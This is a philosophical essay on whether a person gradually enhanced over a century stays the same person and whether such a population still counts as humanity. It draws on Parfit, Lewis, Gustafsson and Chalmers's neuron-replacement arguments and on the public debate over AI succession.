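# Whether gradually enhanced humans remain the same people and still count as humanity

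## The question and the argument from small steps

Human enhancement is the use of technology to increase people's physical or mental capacities beyond what they would otherwise have. It raises an old philosophical question, whether someone who changes a great deal is still the same person, and a less familiar one, whether people who change themselves enough still count as humanity. Both questions are harder when the change is slow, because there never seems to be a moment when the person or the species ended. The second question also matters in practice, because some people want to forbid or postpone the replacement of humanity by artificial minds, and a population that made itself posthuman in small steps might reach a similar outcome without ever doing anything the prohibition covers.

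Suppose Ana, who is thirty and lives in a city of a million people, takes a cognitive upgrade once a year for 100 years. One year it enlarges her working memory, the next it speeds up her learning, and occasionally it keeps her healthy enough to finish the series. Each upgrade preserves 95 per cent of her remaining direct psychological links to the Ana who began. A direct link is, for example, a memory of an event she lived through, an intention she still means to carry out, or a belief or character trait she has kept.

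After one upgrade she has lost one link in twenty, and neither she nor her friends notice much. After fourteen, slightly fewer than half of the original links remain. After fifty, about 8 per cent remain, and after all hundred, roughly 0.6 per cent (0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times), or about sixty links if she started with ten thousand.

Ana's neighbours upgrade in the same way. Children are born with whatever upgrades are current, so a child born in year 60 starts out roughly as enhanced as Ana is after sixty upgrades and has no unenhanced past to lose. The numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to count psychological links, but the case depends only on each step being small and the steps adding up to a large change.

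### Identity, enhancement and the posthuman

Is the woman at the end of the series the same as the woman at the start? "Same" can mean qualitatively identical (exactly alike) or numerically identical (one and the same thing). *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) describes a technician who copies one person's psychological states onto two computers. The uploads have exactly the same psychological states, but there are two of them. Ana at six and Ana at thirty are very different, but nearly everyone would agree that they are one person.

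Questions about survival are questions about numerical identity. In another of Weir's examples, you are about to have half your brain replaced with silicon circuits. You are confident that someone will wake up with the other half of your brain and many of your traits, but you still want to know whether that person will be you. A full list of similarities does not obviously answer that question. After a hundred upgrades, Ana is qualitatively very different from her starting self, but whether she is numerically the same person still has to be argued.

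Moderate enhancement raises a capacity to a level within or near the range that humans have had, while radical enhancement raises it far beyond that range. Ana's early upgrades are moderate. After the later ones, her abilities are far beyond what any human has had, so she counts as radically enhanced, even though no single upgrade has to be bigger than her first.

Transhumanists, who think people should use technology to go beyond human limits, name the stages of enhancement. Weir describes them, following the philosopher Susan Schneider and a document called the Transhumanist FAQ. A human with moderate enhancements is a transhuman, an intermediate form. A being enhanced so radically that it is no longer "unambiguously human by our current standards" is a posthuman. Further enhancement might then give it the abilities of a superintelligent AI. One attraction of enhancement is that hardware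 can be repaired or backed up, while brains decay within decades. Another is that machines can support vastly more intelligence than biological tissue can, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Weir cites.

According to the FAQ, posthumans could be wholly synthetic AIs, enhanced uploads, or the result of "many smaller but cumulatively profound augmentations to a biological human". Ana takes this last route, which Weir mostly leaves aside because his target is the wholesale replacement of the nervous system with artificial parts.

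### The dispute over AI succession

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the beings who inherit and direct the future. Some people favour it. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Sigal Samuel's Vox report, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes what she heard there. Faggella argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is only its present carrier. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences and kinds of moral value that humans could not, he thinks we should let it.

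It is unclear how common the view is. Samuel calls it increasingly influential. Teslo (2026), writing *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco, finds it neither popular nor common there, though she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place. Both are judging from the people they happened to meet. Teslo found that a far more widespread idea is "handover", in which humans survive in comfort and an AI decides where civilisation goes.

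Elon Musk's position shows how much people can move on this. Vox recalls that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts up a larger one. Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

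The opponents include people who build AI. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied that he wanted humanity to surrender its decisions to AI systems. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, even if it were more efficient, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Alexander Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society the same month. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers his post alongside a demand from Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which would block AI succession and much else.

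Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, gives reasons to wait before letting AI replace humans. We do not understand consciousness or value well enough to replace the beings who have them, and the mistake might be irreversible. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would in practice need force or trickery. Kulveit does not rule out a later handover, but he argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so first. If a far more competent humanity then chose to hand over after reflection, that would be very different from being pushed into it by competition.

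This is close to what philosophers call the long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions about the future. It also makes enhancement part of the opponents' position. Kulveit does not specify how people are to get smarter and wiser, but upgrades like Ana's are an obvious candidate. A society that banned AI succession to give itself time to think might well encourage Ana, which makes her case awkward for it.

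Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that his company wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026) quotes this remark with some suspicion in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. The suspicion goes back to a 2017 blog post in which Altman guessed that humans would either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He thought a merge was probably our best case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* replies that the merge would also be an extinction, because the result would no longer be our species.

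So Altman and his critics could agree on everything that would happen, and he would still call it survival while they called it extinction. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two futures. In one, people build AIs from scratch and the AIs displace us, as an invasive species might on an island. In the other, our own lineage continues and radical enhancement transforms it. Torres condemns both, and complains that the label "AI successionism" draws attention to the first and hides the second.

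Torres also splits the transformation into two stages. First some people create or become posthumans, and then the posthumans replace everyone else. Someone could accept the first stage and hope that posthumans would leave ordinary humans alone, although Torres thinks they would have little reason to. In Ana's city, everybody takes the upgrades and nobody is left to be displaced, so any replacement there has to be the transformation itself.

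### The argument

Suppose, then, that Ana's city has a law against AI succession and none against enhancement. Someone who wants to show that the whole century is lawful can argue like this:

1. No single upgrade ends a person.
2. Such steps can be chained.
3. A population in which no step ends humanity is still humanity.
4. A ban on AI succession applies only where something else replaces humanity.
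5. So no step breaks the ban.

Lines 1 to 4 are premises and line 5 is the conclusion. Ana still has 95 per cent of her links after her first yearly upgrade, and it would be strange to say that she had died. The same is true of every later upgrade, including the last, because each changes her about as little, compared with the year before, as the first did.

Premise 2 then links the years. If the woman of year 1 is Ana, and the woman of year 2 is the woman of year 1, then the woman of year 2 is Ana, and so on up to year 100. This follows from the ordinary logic of numerical identity, by which if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Words like "human" work differently, since two people can both be human without being the same person. Extending "still human" from year to year requires a further assumption, the tolerance premise, that a small enough change never alters whether a term applies.

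Premise 3 is about the city rather than Ana. It has to cover births and deaths as well as upgrades, since many inhabitants of year 100 did not exist in year 0. The reasoning is that each year's population descends from the previous year's, closely resembles it and lives alongside it, so humanity cannot have ended in any such year. Premise 4 is about the law. A ban on succession is a ban on replacement, and humanity has not been replaced if the city is still humanity.

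The conclusion is uncomfortable when we compare Ana's city with a second city under the same law. In its first year, the second city builds a million artificial minds, each with the abilities that Ana and her neighbours will have a century later, and puts them in charge in place of its human residents. That is AI succession on any reading, and the law forbids it. Yet by the end of the century, both cities could be run by minds with similar abilities, about equally remote from the people who passed the law. If the argument is sound, the law forbids only the second city's change.

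One could conclude from this that enhancement is a legitimate way for humanity to grow, or that there is a mistake in a premise or in the drafting of the ban. The argument alone does not show which conclusion is right.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

The argument is appealing in large part because it is easy to move from talking about Ana to talking about humanity. It involves at least four questions.

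Whether Ana survives as the same individual is a separate question from whether she is still human, which concerns the kind of being she is, and the two questions can have different answers. Transhumanists hope to survive as posthumans, in which case they would still exist but would not be human, or at least not clearly so. Conversely, the upgrade in year 40 might go wrong and leave a healthy, ordinary human mind in Ana's body with none of her memories, plans or character. Many people would then say that Ana is gone, even though the patient is human.

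Whether the city is still humanity is a question about a population. An ordinary city loses nearly all its inhabitants over a century and nobody thinks humanity has ended there, so a population can remain humanity even though its members die. It is less obvious whether the million could all survive as individuals and yet stop being humanity. The law depends on whether the city is still humanity, while premise 1 is about persons. No premise is directly about whether Ana is human, although premise 3 is hard to believe without some view on that.

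Another question is whether any of this matters. Weir's paper centers on a claim by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared persons to nations. Once we know how far England's people, territory, culture and politics carried over after the conquest of 1066, there may be no further fact about whether it remained the same nation, only a partly arbitrary decision about how much continuity to require. Most of us can accept that about England, and perhaps about Ana's city, but we resist it about ourselves because it seems that either I will wake up tomorrow or I won't.

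Parfit still thought that persons are like nations, and he concluded that identity is not what we should care about in survival. He thought some concern for the psychological ties themselves, which he called Relation R, is reasonable but should fade as they weaken. If he is right, someone could prove that the woman of year 100 is Ana without showing that Ana in year 0 has much reason to look forward to being her.

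## How psychological continuity survives slow change

The claim that no single upgrade ends a person (premise 1 of the argument) gets much of its appeal from a theory of personal identity. According to the theory, a person survives as long as each stretch of her mental life has strong ties to the next, even if the beginning and the end have little in common. Derek Parfit gave the theory its best-known form. If he is right, Ana is the same person throughout the century. But he also thought that being the same person matters much less than we would expect, and many of his critics dispute that second claim.

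### From memory to a chain of links

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time. On this view, Ana is the same person as the girl who broke her arm at nine if she remembers breaking it. Taken literally, this means that nobody can forget anything they have done. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objects that he put on his shirt that morning but cannot remember doing so.

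Thomas Reid, writing in the eighteenth century, found a worse problem with Locke's test. A boy is flogged, grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and becomes an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is impossible because numerical identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

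Parfit repairs the memory account by counting other direct links, such as carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief or desire, and by allowing the links to form a chain. The general need not remember the boy's flogging, as long as he has links to the officer and the officer has links to the boy.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological links, and it comes in degrees. Ana today might have several thousand links to Ana yesterday, or only one, which would be too few. Parfit doubts that anyone can say precisely how many are enough, but he suggests that connectedness is strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

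The theory needs the chain because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Premise 2 depends on this. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit was strongly connected each day to himself the day before, but he had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier. Continuity is transitive because two chains laid end to end make a longer chain. If an unbroken chain runs from Ana at thirty to Ana at sixty, and another from sixty to ninety, then one runs from thirty to ninety, no matter how many direct connections there are between Ana at thirty and Ana at ninety.

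The theory may seem circular. If people can only remember their own experiences, as we ordinarily say, we would have to know who someone is before we could say what she remembers. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, avoids this with quasi-memory, an idea he takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory depends on it in the way that ordinary memories depend on experiences. The definition doesn't require the person who seems to remember the experience to be the person who had it. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences, and Parfit treats intentions in a similar way.

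The theory also has to deal with a case that Parfit adapted from David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both patients wake up with his character and apparent memories of his life. Both are psychologically continuous with him, but he cannot be identical to both, since they are two different people. Parfit therefore adds a no-branching clause: continuity amounts to identity only if nobody else alive at the time is also continuous with the same earlier person. Ana satisfies this clause because her upgrades never produce a second Ana. She would not satisfy it if the clinic also woke up a copy of her as she was before each upgrade.

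The remaining question is what must cause the continuity. Most people would not call it survival if a stranger had all Ana's beliefs and apparent memories by coincidence. Parfit distinguishes three views about which causes count: only the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of the brain; any reliable cause; or any cause. On the narrowest view, radical and unwanted changes of character break continuity of character if they come from direct tampering with the brain, but changes that people make deliberately, or that come with age, do not. Ana's upgrades are hard to classify because they may well tamper directly with her brain, but she asked for them and each one is small.

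Parfit defines Relation R as psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. In his account of what matters in survival, he allows any cause.

### Ana's links over the century

After n upgrades, Ana keeps a fraction 0.95^n of her psychological links to her starting self. Her links to who she was a year earlier follow a different pattern.

| Upgrades so far | Links left to Ana in year 0 | Links left to Ana the year before |
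|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 13 | 51% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

The right-hand column never changes because Ana forms new links as she loses old ones. In year 60 she has memories, plans and opinions from year 59 that have nothing to do with who she was at the start. If the upgrades are no more likely to break newer links than older ones, the share of links that survives from one year to another depends only on the number of years between them. Just over half of her links from year 37 remain in year 50, and the same share of her links from year 50 remains in year 63.

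Parfit's threshold applies to the links between one day and the next, and Ana easily meets it. If the clinic does each year's upgrade overnight, she wakes with about 95 per cent of the links that an ordinary night would leave her. The rest of the year is ordinary, so the chain holds for the whole century.

Ana would still meet the threshold if she changed much faster. An upgrade that removed half her links every night would leave enough by Parfit's definition. After eight nights she would have 0.4 per cent of the original links, fewer than she has after a hundred years at her actual pace. So the theory does not require change to be slow in any ordinary sense. The choice of "half" therefore seems important, but Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, agrees with an earlier critic, Anthony Brueckner, that it is hard to see why that number should be special.

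The calculation gives every link equal weight, although losing a religious faith matters more than forgetting a dentist's appointment, and Parfit himself suggests giving more weight to links that are distinctive of a particular person. It also leaves out ordinary forgetting, which would make the decline steeper, and the chance that a better memory would restore some lost links. Its biggest assumption is that each upgrade removes 5 per cent of the remaining links, with every link equally likely to be lost. If a tenth of Ana's links (such as her native language, sense of humour and attachment to her sister) survived every upgrade, the total would level off at slightly over 10 per cent.

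Ordinary aging also produces low counts. A woman of eighty probably remembers one or two scenes, if any, from when she was three. She holds few of the beliefs she held then and is carrying out none of the plans she had. Nearly everyone would still say that she is the same person, so a low count does not by itself show that Ana no longer exists.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a three-year-old has few settled beliefs or plans to lose, whereas Ana starts at thirty with an adult character. Most people at eighty still have a good deal in common with themselves at thirty.

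### Successive selves

In his 1971 paper Parfit imagined beings much like Ana in her later years. They have everlasting bodies that gradually change in appearance, and they never divide or merge. Their direct psychological links last only for limited periods, as ours do, so no direct links connect distant parts of their lives.

These beings have a reason to think of themselves as immortal, since their mental lives are continuous. Parfit thinks they would do better to talk differently, because when one of them says "I spent some years at sea", a listener cannot infer that the speaker remembers the sea, has anything like the sailor's character, or still has any of the sailor's plans. We could infer such things if one of us said it.

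Parfit proposes that the beings he imagines use "I" only for the times to which they are most strongly connected. After a marked change of character or a big loss of memory, one of them might say, for example, that an earlier self had gone to sea. As the connections weaken, "my most recent self" gives way to "one of my distant selves" and then "hardly one of my past selves". Where no direct link remains, there is only an "ancestral self". Speakers choose where to draw these lines and may draw them differently on different occasions. Parfit thinks we could talk about our own lives this way too, and that it would come surprisingly naturally.

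In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit says that by successive selves he did not mean that the beings keep dying and giving way to successors. Successive selves are no more a new sort of object than medieval England is, and he did not want us to stop talking about persons. Continuity unites the whole series, while connectedness unites each self within it. He thinks we could say "it's no longer him" only if there were a break in continuity.

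Parfit would say that one person lives through all hundred of Ana's upgrades. By year 100 she has about sixty of her ten thousand original psychological links, and she might say that the woman of year 0 was hardly one of her past selves. If she went on to year 180, she would have about one link left, and soon after that the woman of year 0 would be only an ancestral self.

### Lewis's Methuselah

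In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the American philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both Parfit's view that Relation R is what matters in survival and the common-sense view that identity is what matters. He therefore treated a person as spread out in time and made up of stages, each of which is the person during some period. On his account, a person is a collection of stages in which every stage has Relation R to every other, and to which no further stage can be added without breaking that condition. The first and last stages must therefore be connected to each other directly, not only through a chain of stages between them.

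Lewis's test case is Methuselah, who lives for 969 years. Methuselah's memories and character fade at a roughly normal rate, but he lives so long that very little lasts from one end of his life to the other. Lewis thought we should count him as literally a different person after about 150 years. If, to pick a definite figure, two stages have Relation R only when they are no more than 137 years apart, then every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a person. These stretches overlap, so a great many persons share each stage in the middle of his life.

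Lewis makes this less alarming by counting persons who share their present stage as one, so there is only one man at the table.

We can do the same with Ana if we take half the links as the cut-off, count one stage for each year, and ignore her life before thirty. Years 0 to 13 then make up one person, years 1 to 14 another, and so on. This gives 88 people over the century, none of whom lasts all of it, and Ana's stage at year 50 belongs to fourteen of them.

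These figures depend heavily on the cut-off, and we can't work out where to put it from the facts about Ana. If a tenth of the links is enough, each person lasts 44 years, but if half of one per cent is enough, a single person lasts from start to finish.

Lewis's account has the odd consequence that, with the cut-off at half, every upgrade after the thirteenth ends a person, so premise 1 of the argument from small steps is false. Nobody would notice this ending, and it is not much like a death, because nearly all of that person's stages also belong to somebody who carries on. Chaining also fails, because years 0 and 13 belong to one person and years 13 and 14 belong to another, but no person includes both year 0 and year 14. Identity is still transitive, but "is part of the same person as" is not transitive when persons overlap. These consequences are hardly an objection to enhancement in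 particular, since they apply equally to Methuselah, who never had an upgrade.

Parfit replied that Lewis cannot keep both of the views he wanted to combine. His example was the man who divides, but the argument also applies to Ana. In year 5, the person who lasts from year 0 to 13 and the person who lasts from year 1 to 14 share a stage. That stage is nine years from year 14, close enough for 63 per cent of the links to survive, so it has Relation R to the woman of year 14. But year 14 is not part of the first person's life. The first person therefore has Relation R to a woman who is not her, so the relation that is supposed to matter can hold without identity.

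Lewis replied to the original objection that people who share a stage also share its desire to survive, so it is harder to say that one of them in particular wanted something and failed to get it. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) concludes that his way of counting does not reconcile the view with common sense, and that the view leads to further absurdities.

Parfit also thinks an ambiguity misled Lewis. When we say "He'll be a different person", we usually mean that the same man will have changed. This is no more puzzling when said of Methuselah than of a nephew who has joined the army.

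### Why identity may not be what matters

Parfit argues that identity is not what matters in survival by imagining a man whose brain is divided. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so it seems that the man would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and the other half perished. Now suppose the other half is also transplanted successfully, into a second body. The man's relation to the first patient is unchanged, so the second success can hardly make the outcome a failure. Yet he is not identical to either patient. If dividing is about as good as ordinary survival but does not preserve identity, then something other than identity must make survival worth having. Parfit thinks it is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause.

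Nobody in Ana's city divides, but identity and Relation R also differ in a way that affects everybody, because identity is all or nothing and connectedness comes in degrees. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) uses this difference to argue against the view, held by the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that a rational person must be equally concerned about every part of her future. Sidgwick thought that my feelings in a year should matter to me as much as my feelings in the next minute, if I could predict them equally well.

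Parfit's first premise is that personal identity over time consists only in psychological continuity and connectedness and their bodily basis, and that some of these relations weaken over time. His second is that it is not irrational to care less about an important relation when there is less of it. It follows that Ana at thirty may rationally care less about the parts of her life to which she will have fewer links. She would care less because of the lost connections rather than the passage of time, so her concern for next week would barely change.

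An obvious reply is that year 100 is just as much part of Ana's future as next Tuesday. Parfit agrees but thinks this is trivial. In one sense, all our relatives are equally our relatives, and we have known since Darwin that they include birds. It doesn't follow that birds should inherit as much as our children, or that Ana should care as much about year 100 as about next Tuesday.

For ordinary lives, Parfit claims only that people are permitted to care less about the distant future. But he adds that if hardly any connectedness were left, the relation would have to count for less, and Ana is close to that point in year 100. He gives no formula for how much less. If Ana's concern were proportional to the number of links, then at thirty she would accept up to 169 hours of pain in year 100 to avoid one hour now.

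Imposing a great burden on one's later self for a small gain now sounds monstrous, and Parfit suggests that we should perhaps treat such choices as immoral even if they are not irrational. They make things worse overall, as imposing the same burden on a stranger would.

Parfit admits that most people reject his first premise, since they believe that being the same person is a further fact beyond the links. Richard Swinburne, who defends this view, says that if identity were nothing more than the continuities, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. Parfit answers that the continuities seem worthless only in comparison with the supposed further fact. If there is no such fact, they may be what matters most. Among his main reasons for thinking that there is none are his spectrum cases, in which surgeons turn someone into a different person cell by cell.

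In *What Matters in Survival*, Ehring (2021) argues that Parfit did not go far enough. Ehring's view, which he calls survival nihilism, is that no relation to a future individual gives anyone a basic reason for self-concern. If he is right, Ana's upgrades don't deprive her of a basic reason to care about herself at thirty-one, because she would have had none without them.

### Does concern fade with the links?

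Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, objects to Parfit's argument that connectedness matters in addition to continuity. Parfit's three reasons were that we want to keep our memories, we want our lives to have some overall unity, and we do not want certain parts of our characters to change. Steuwer accepts that we want these things, but argues that wanting the connections to last is different from caring less about the future person if they don't.

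Suppose you learn that somebody will torture you after you have lost many of your memories and plans, and perhaps much of your character, to Alzheimer's disease. Steuwer thinks the prospect should horrify you as much as it would if you were going to stay well. He compares this self-concern to the concern of parents, who hope their children will be happy and successful but don't stop caring about the ones who aren't. If he is right, continuity is enough for full self-concern, and Ana at thirty should dread torture in year 100 as much as torture in year 10.

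He also points out that people hope to grow and develop, even if they are content with themselves and cannot name anything they would change. This fits enhancement well, because Ana presumably takes the upgrades to become different.

The Alzheimer's example is persuasive, but Parfit could reply that our horror depends on believing in a further fact, and he thinks there is no such fact. We can also easily imagine being the patient, who has the same brain, even if it is failing, and who will suffer in a way we understand. It is much less clear what to feel about the woman of year 100, whose mind may be so unlike Ana's that Ana cannot tell what would hurt her.

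Other critics argue that something besides Relation R unites a person's life. Christine Korsgaard and Simon Blackburn, in replies that Steuwer describes as Kantian, say that we have to act, and that acting requires each of us to be a single agent, whatever the metaphysics of persons turns out to be. David Brink adds that if stages of people were agents, there would be far too many overlapping agents. This is a fair point about Ana, because a hundred-year course of upgrades is a plan that someone has to make, pay for and stick to, and it is much more natural to credit it to one agent than to 88. But by year 100 she may have none of the aims that led her to start, and it is less clear that the need to act can unite her with someone whose reasons no longer motivate her.

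### Whether psychology is enough

Gustafsson argues that no purely psychological relation can be what matters in survival. He calls a relation "purely psychological" if its links do not have to run through one continuing brain.

Gustafsson begins with a variant of Reid's story, in which the old general remembers the flogging but nothing from the capture of a flag onwards. Parfit has a more everyday version. You take a sleeping pill, stay awake for an hour, and in the morning have no memory of the second half of that hour. If only memories count as links, then during that second half hour no chain runs forward from you to the person who will wake up. You would then have no more reason to be concerned about tomorrow than if the pill had been a fatal poison, which Gustafsson finds absurd.

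If the chain can go back before it goes forward, it connects you in the lost half hour to yourself tomorrow morning, through yourself an hour earlier. But it also connects each of the two patients who result from a divided brain to the other's future, through the original man. Each would then have the special concern for the other's future that people have for their own, which is implausible because they are different people leading separate lives.

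The other option is to count beliefs and desires as links, since you keep most of yours overnight, but this would also count links between different people. Suppose one of the two patients publishes a philosophy paper, and the other reads it and adopts the writer's most fundamental beliefs. The reader's beliefs now depend on the writer's, but no amount of such influence would give the writer a reason to look forward to the reader's old age as if it were his own. Gustafsson thinks we can exclude these links only by requiring the normal cause, which is a continuing brain, or something similar. The account would then no longer be purely psychological.

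If Gustafsson is right, it matters how Ana's upgrades work. If they train her brain, medicate it or add to it, her links keep their normal cause, and the argument doesn't apply to her. If they gradually replace her brain, preserving the links may not be enough. Gustafsson says it is no longer clear whether uploading a mind to a computer would preserve what matters, even if the upload were conscious.

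Defenders of Parfit can still ask why the cause should matter when the effects are the same. Parfit draws a comparison with artificial eyes, which might one day use a lens and a tiny computer to give blind people the visual experiences they used to have. Perhaps this would not strictly be seeing, but it would be just as good. Gustafsson concedes that anyone who insists on the normal cause has to explain why it makes a difference. He prefers a third view, that the continuity of conscious experience is what matters.

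Suikkanen reports in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit himself briefly adopted animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal, in the 1990s before returning to a more sophisticated version of his earlier position. On the animalist view, Ana lasts exactly as long as the organism does, regardless of how many psychological links she keeps.

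## What replacing neurons one at a time shows

Some of Ana's upgrades might replace parts of her brain. If Gustafsson is right, it is unclear whether she would survive this, however many of her psychological links she kept. Philosophers have worked for more than forty years on a simplified version of this problem, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until no neurons remain. If the patient at the end is conscious and is the same person who went in, then a person can outlive the material of her brain. That would be encouraging for Ana, but her case differs because her upgrades are meant to change what her brain does.

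### The procedure

The best-known version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Mind Uploading* (2014) describes a method called nanotransfer. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches to a neuron. The device learns how the neuron behaves and which other neurons it connects to. Once it can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place. The process repeats until every neuron has been replaced. The artificial parts might compute inside the skull or on an outside computer that exchanges radio signals with the brain.

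Each replacement is a functional duplicate that gives the same outputs as the original neuron for the same inputs. The remaining neurons and the muscles therefore receive the same signals they would have received without the procedure. A patient who said she was conscious beforehand will keep saying so throughout. Chalmers calls this gradual uploading. The main alternative is scan-and-copy, in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and use the data to build an artificial brain or a computer simulation.

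Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, lists several earlier discussions of replacing neurons gradually, including one by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980 and one by the philosopher John Searle in 1992. Pylyshyn was replying to Searle's argument that running a program is not enough to give a machine understanding. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a brain layer by layer.

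Nobody can yet replace a brain one neuron at a time. Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, describes brain-computer interfaces, which could in principle take over one mental function after another, and whole brain emulation, which would rebuild a scanned brain as a computer model. He considers both immature. The interfaces would need electrodes in the cortex to record neurons in enough detail, and most researchers think that mapping every neuron and synapse would require slicing up the brain for an electron microscope. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that replacing a whole brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Over 100 months, the rate would still be about 330 a second.

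### Would the patient stay conscious?

Chalmers's argument about consciousness begins by supposing the opposite of what he wants to prove, that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, called Robot, has no experiences. Between the person and Robot is a long series of cases, each with slightly more silicon than the one before. Consciousness would then have to disappear somewhere in the series, either suddenly or gradually.

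If conscious experience disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron wipes out an entire field of rich experience. We could turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Chalmers points out that the known laws of nature contain no jumps like this. We could also replace the crucial neuron in smaller pieces, until swapping a few molecules determined whether the experience was there. He admits that nobody can disprove a sudden disappearance but thinks it very unlikely.

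To test the gradual option, he imagines Joe, who is about halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. An ordinary spectator sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Joe, whose consciousness has faded, experiences a tepid pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. But because Joe functions exactly as the ordinary spectator does, he exclaims at the bright colours, complains about the noise and, as far as his thinking goes, believes what he says. So although Joe is rational and conscious, he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

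Chalmers finds Joe implausible. When our experience fades as we fall asleep, our functioning changes too, and we do not keep insisting that we are wide awake. In the cases we know of, people who are thinking clearly and paying attention can judge their own experiences fairly well. He concludes that consciousness most likely persists in full through the whole series, and that Robot is conscious too.

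Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument, though it resembles one. A sorites argument reaches a doubtful conclusion by repeating a step that seems harmless each time. Chalmers doesn't assume that a single neuron can never make a difference, and he allows for a continuum of fading cases. He objects to what the cases in the middle would have to be like.

Another argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose silicon made people see blue where neurons made them see red. Surgeons could then give someone a silicon backup for part of her visual system and a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change how the apple on her desk looked to her, from red to blue and back, but she would notice nothing because her brain would function just as before. Chalmers found this even less believable than Joe's case, but Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*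 that Chalmers now considers the argument about Joe the stronger of the two.

### Biological views of consciousness

Searle thought consciousness might well shrink as silicon replaced the neurons. In the version Chalmers quotes, doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, this patient knows exactly what is happening but can't tell anyone.

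Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be this horrified realisation. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if he had been calmly enjoying a basketball game. The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are horrified. So the new belief would have to exist without any change in how the brain works. This seems to me a good answer to Searle's story, but it doesn't settle Joe's case, because Joe has no new beliefs.

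Two other objections concern Joe. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block says Joe's mind is malfunctioning, because he has completely lost the ability to look inward and report his experience. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions as a healthy person does, but whether that is enough is part of the dispute. Eric Schwitzgebel's "audience problem", summarised on downes.ca, is that people who doubt silicon can be conscious have no reason to trust a partly silicon person who assures them that it can. This weakens the experiment as a demonstration more than it weakens the argument, which relies on how odd Joe's mistakes are rather than on his word. Chalmers says there would be little point in trying the switch, because we already know what the patient would report.

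Still, he expects such reports to persuade people in practice. He predicts in *Mind Uploading* that once our friends and relatives have partly artificial brains and behave normally, few of us will seriously think they lack consciousness. He may well be right about what people will think, but these friends and relatives would behave the same way even if they were not conscious.

Mogensen offers the most careful response. He considers a biological theory on which a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, just as water is a particular chemical substance and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because it becomes less clear that the thing in the skull is a brain.

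About halfway through the replacements, then, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the vivid experience. He definitely doesn't have a faded one, because the pattern never turned into the pattern for seeing pink. So he isn't definitely wrong about his experiences, as he would be if they had faded. Replacing any one neuron also doesn't take him from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious. The theory avoids both outcomes that Chalmers finds incredible, and Robot still ends up with no experience.

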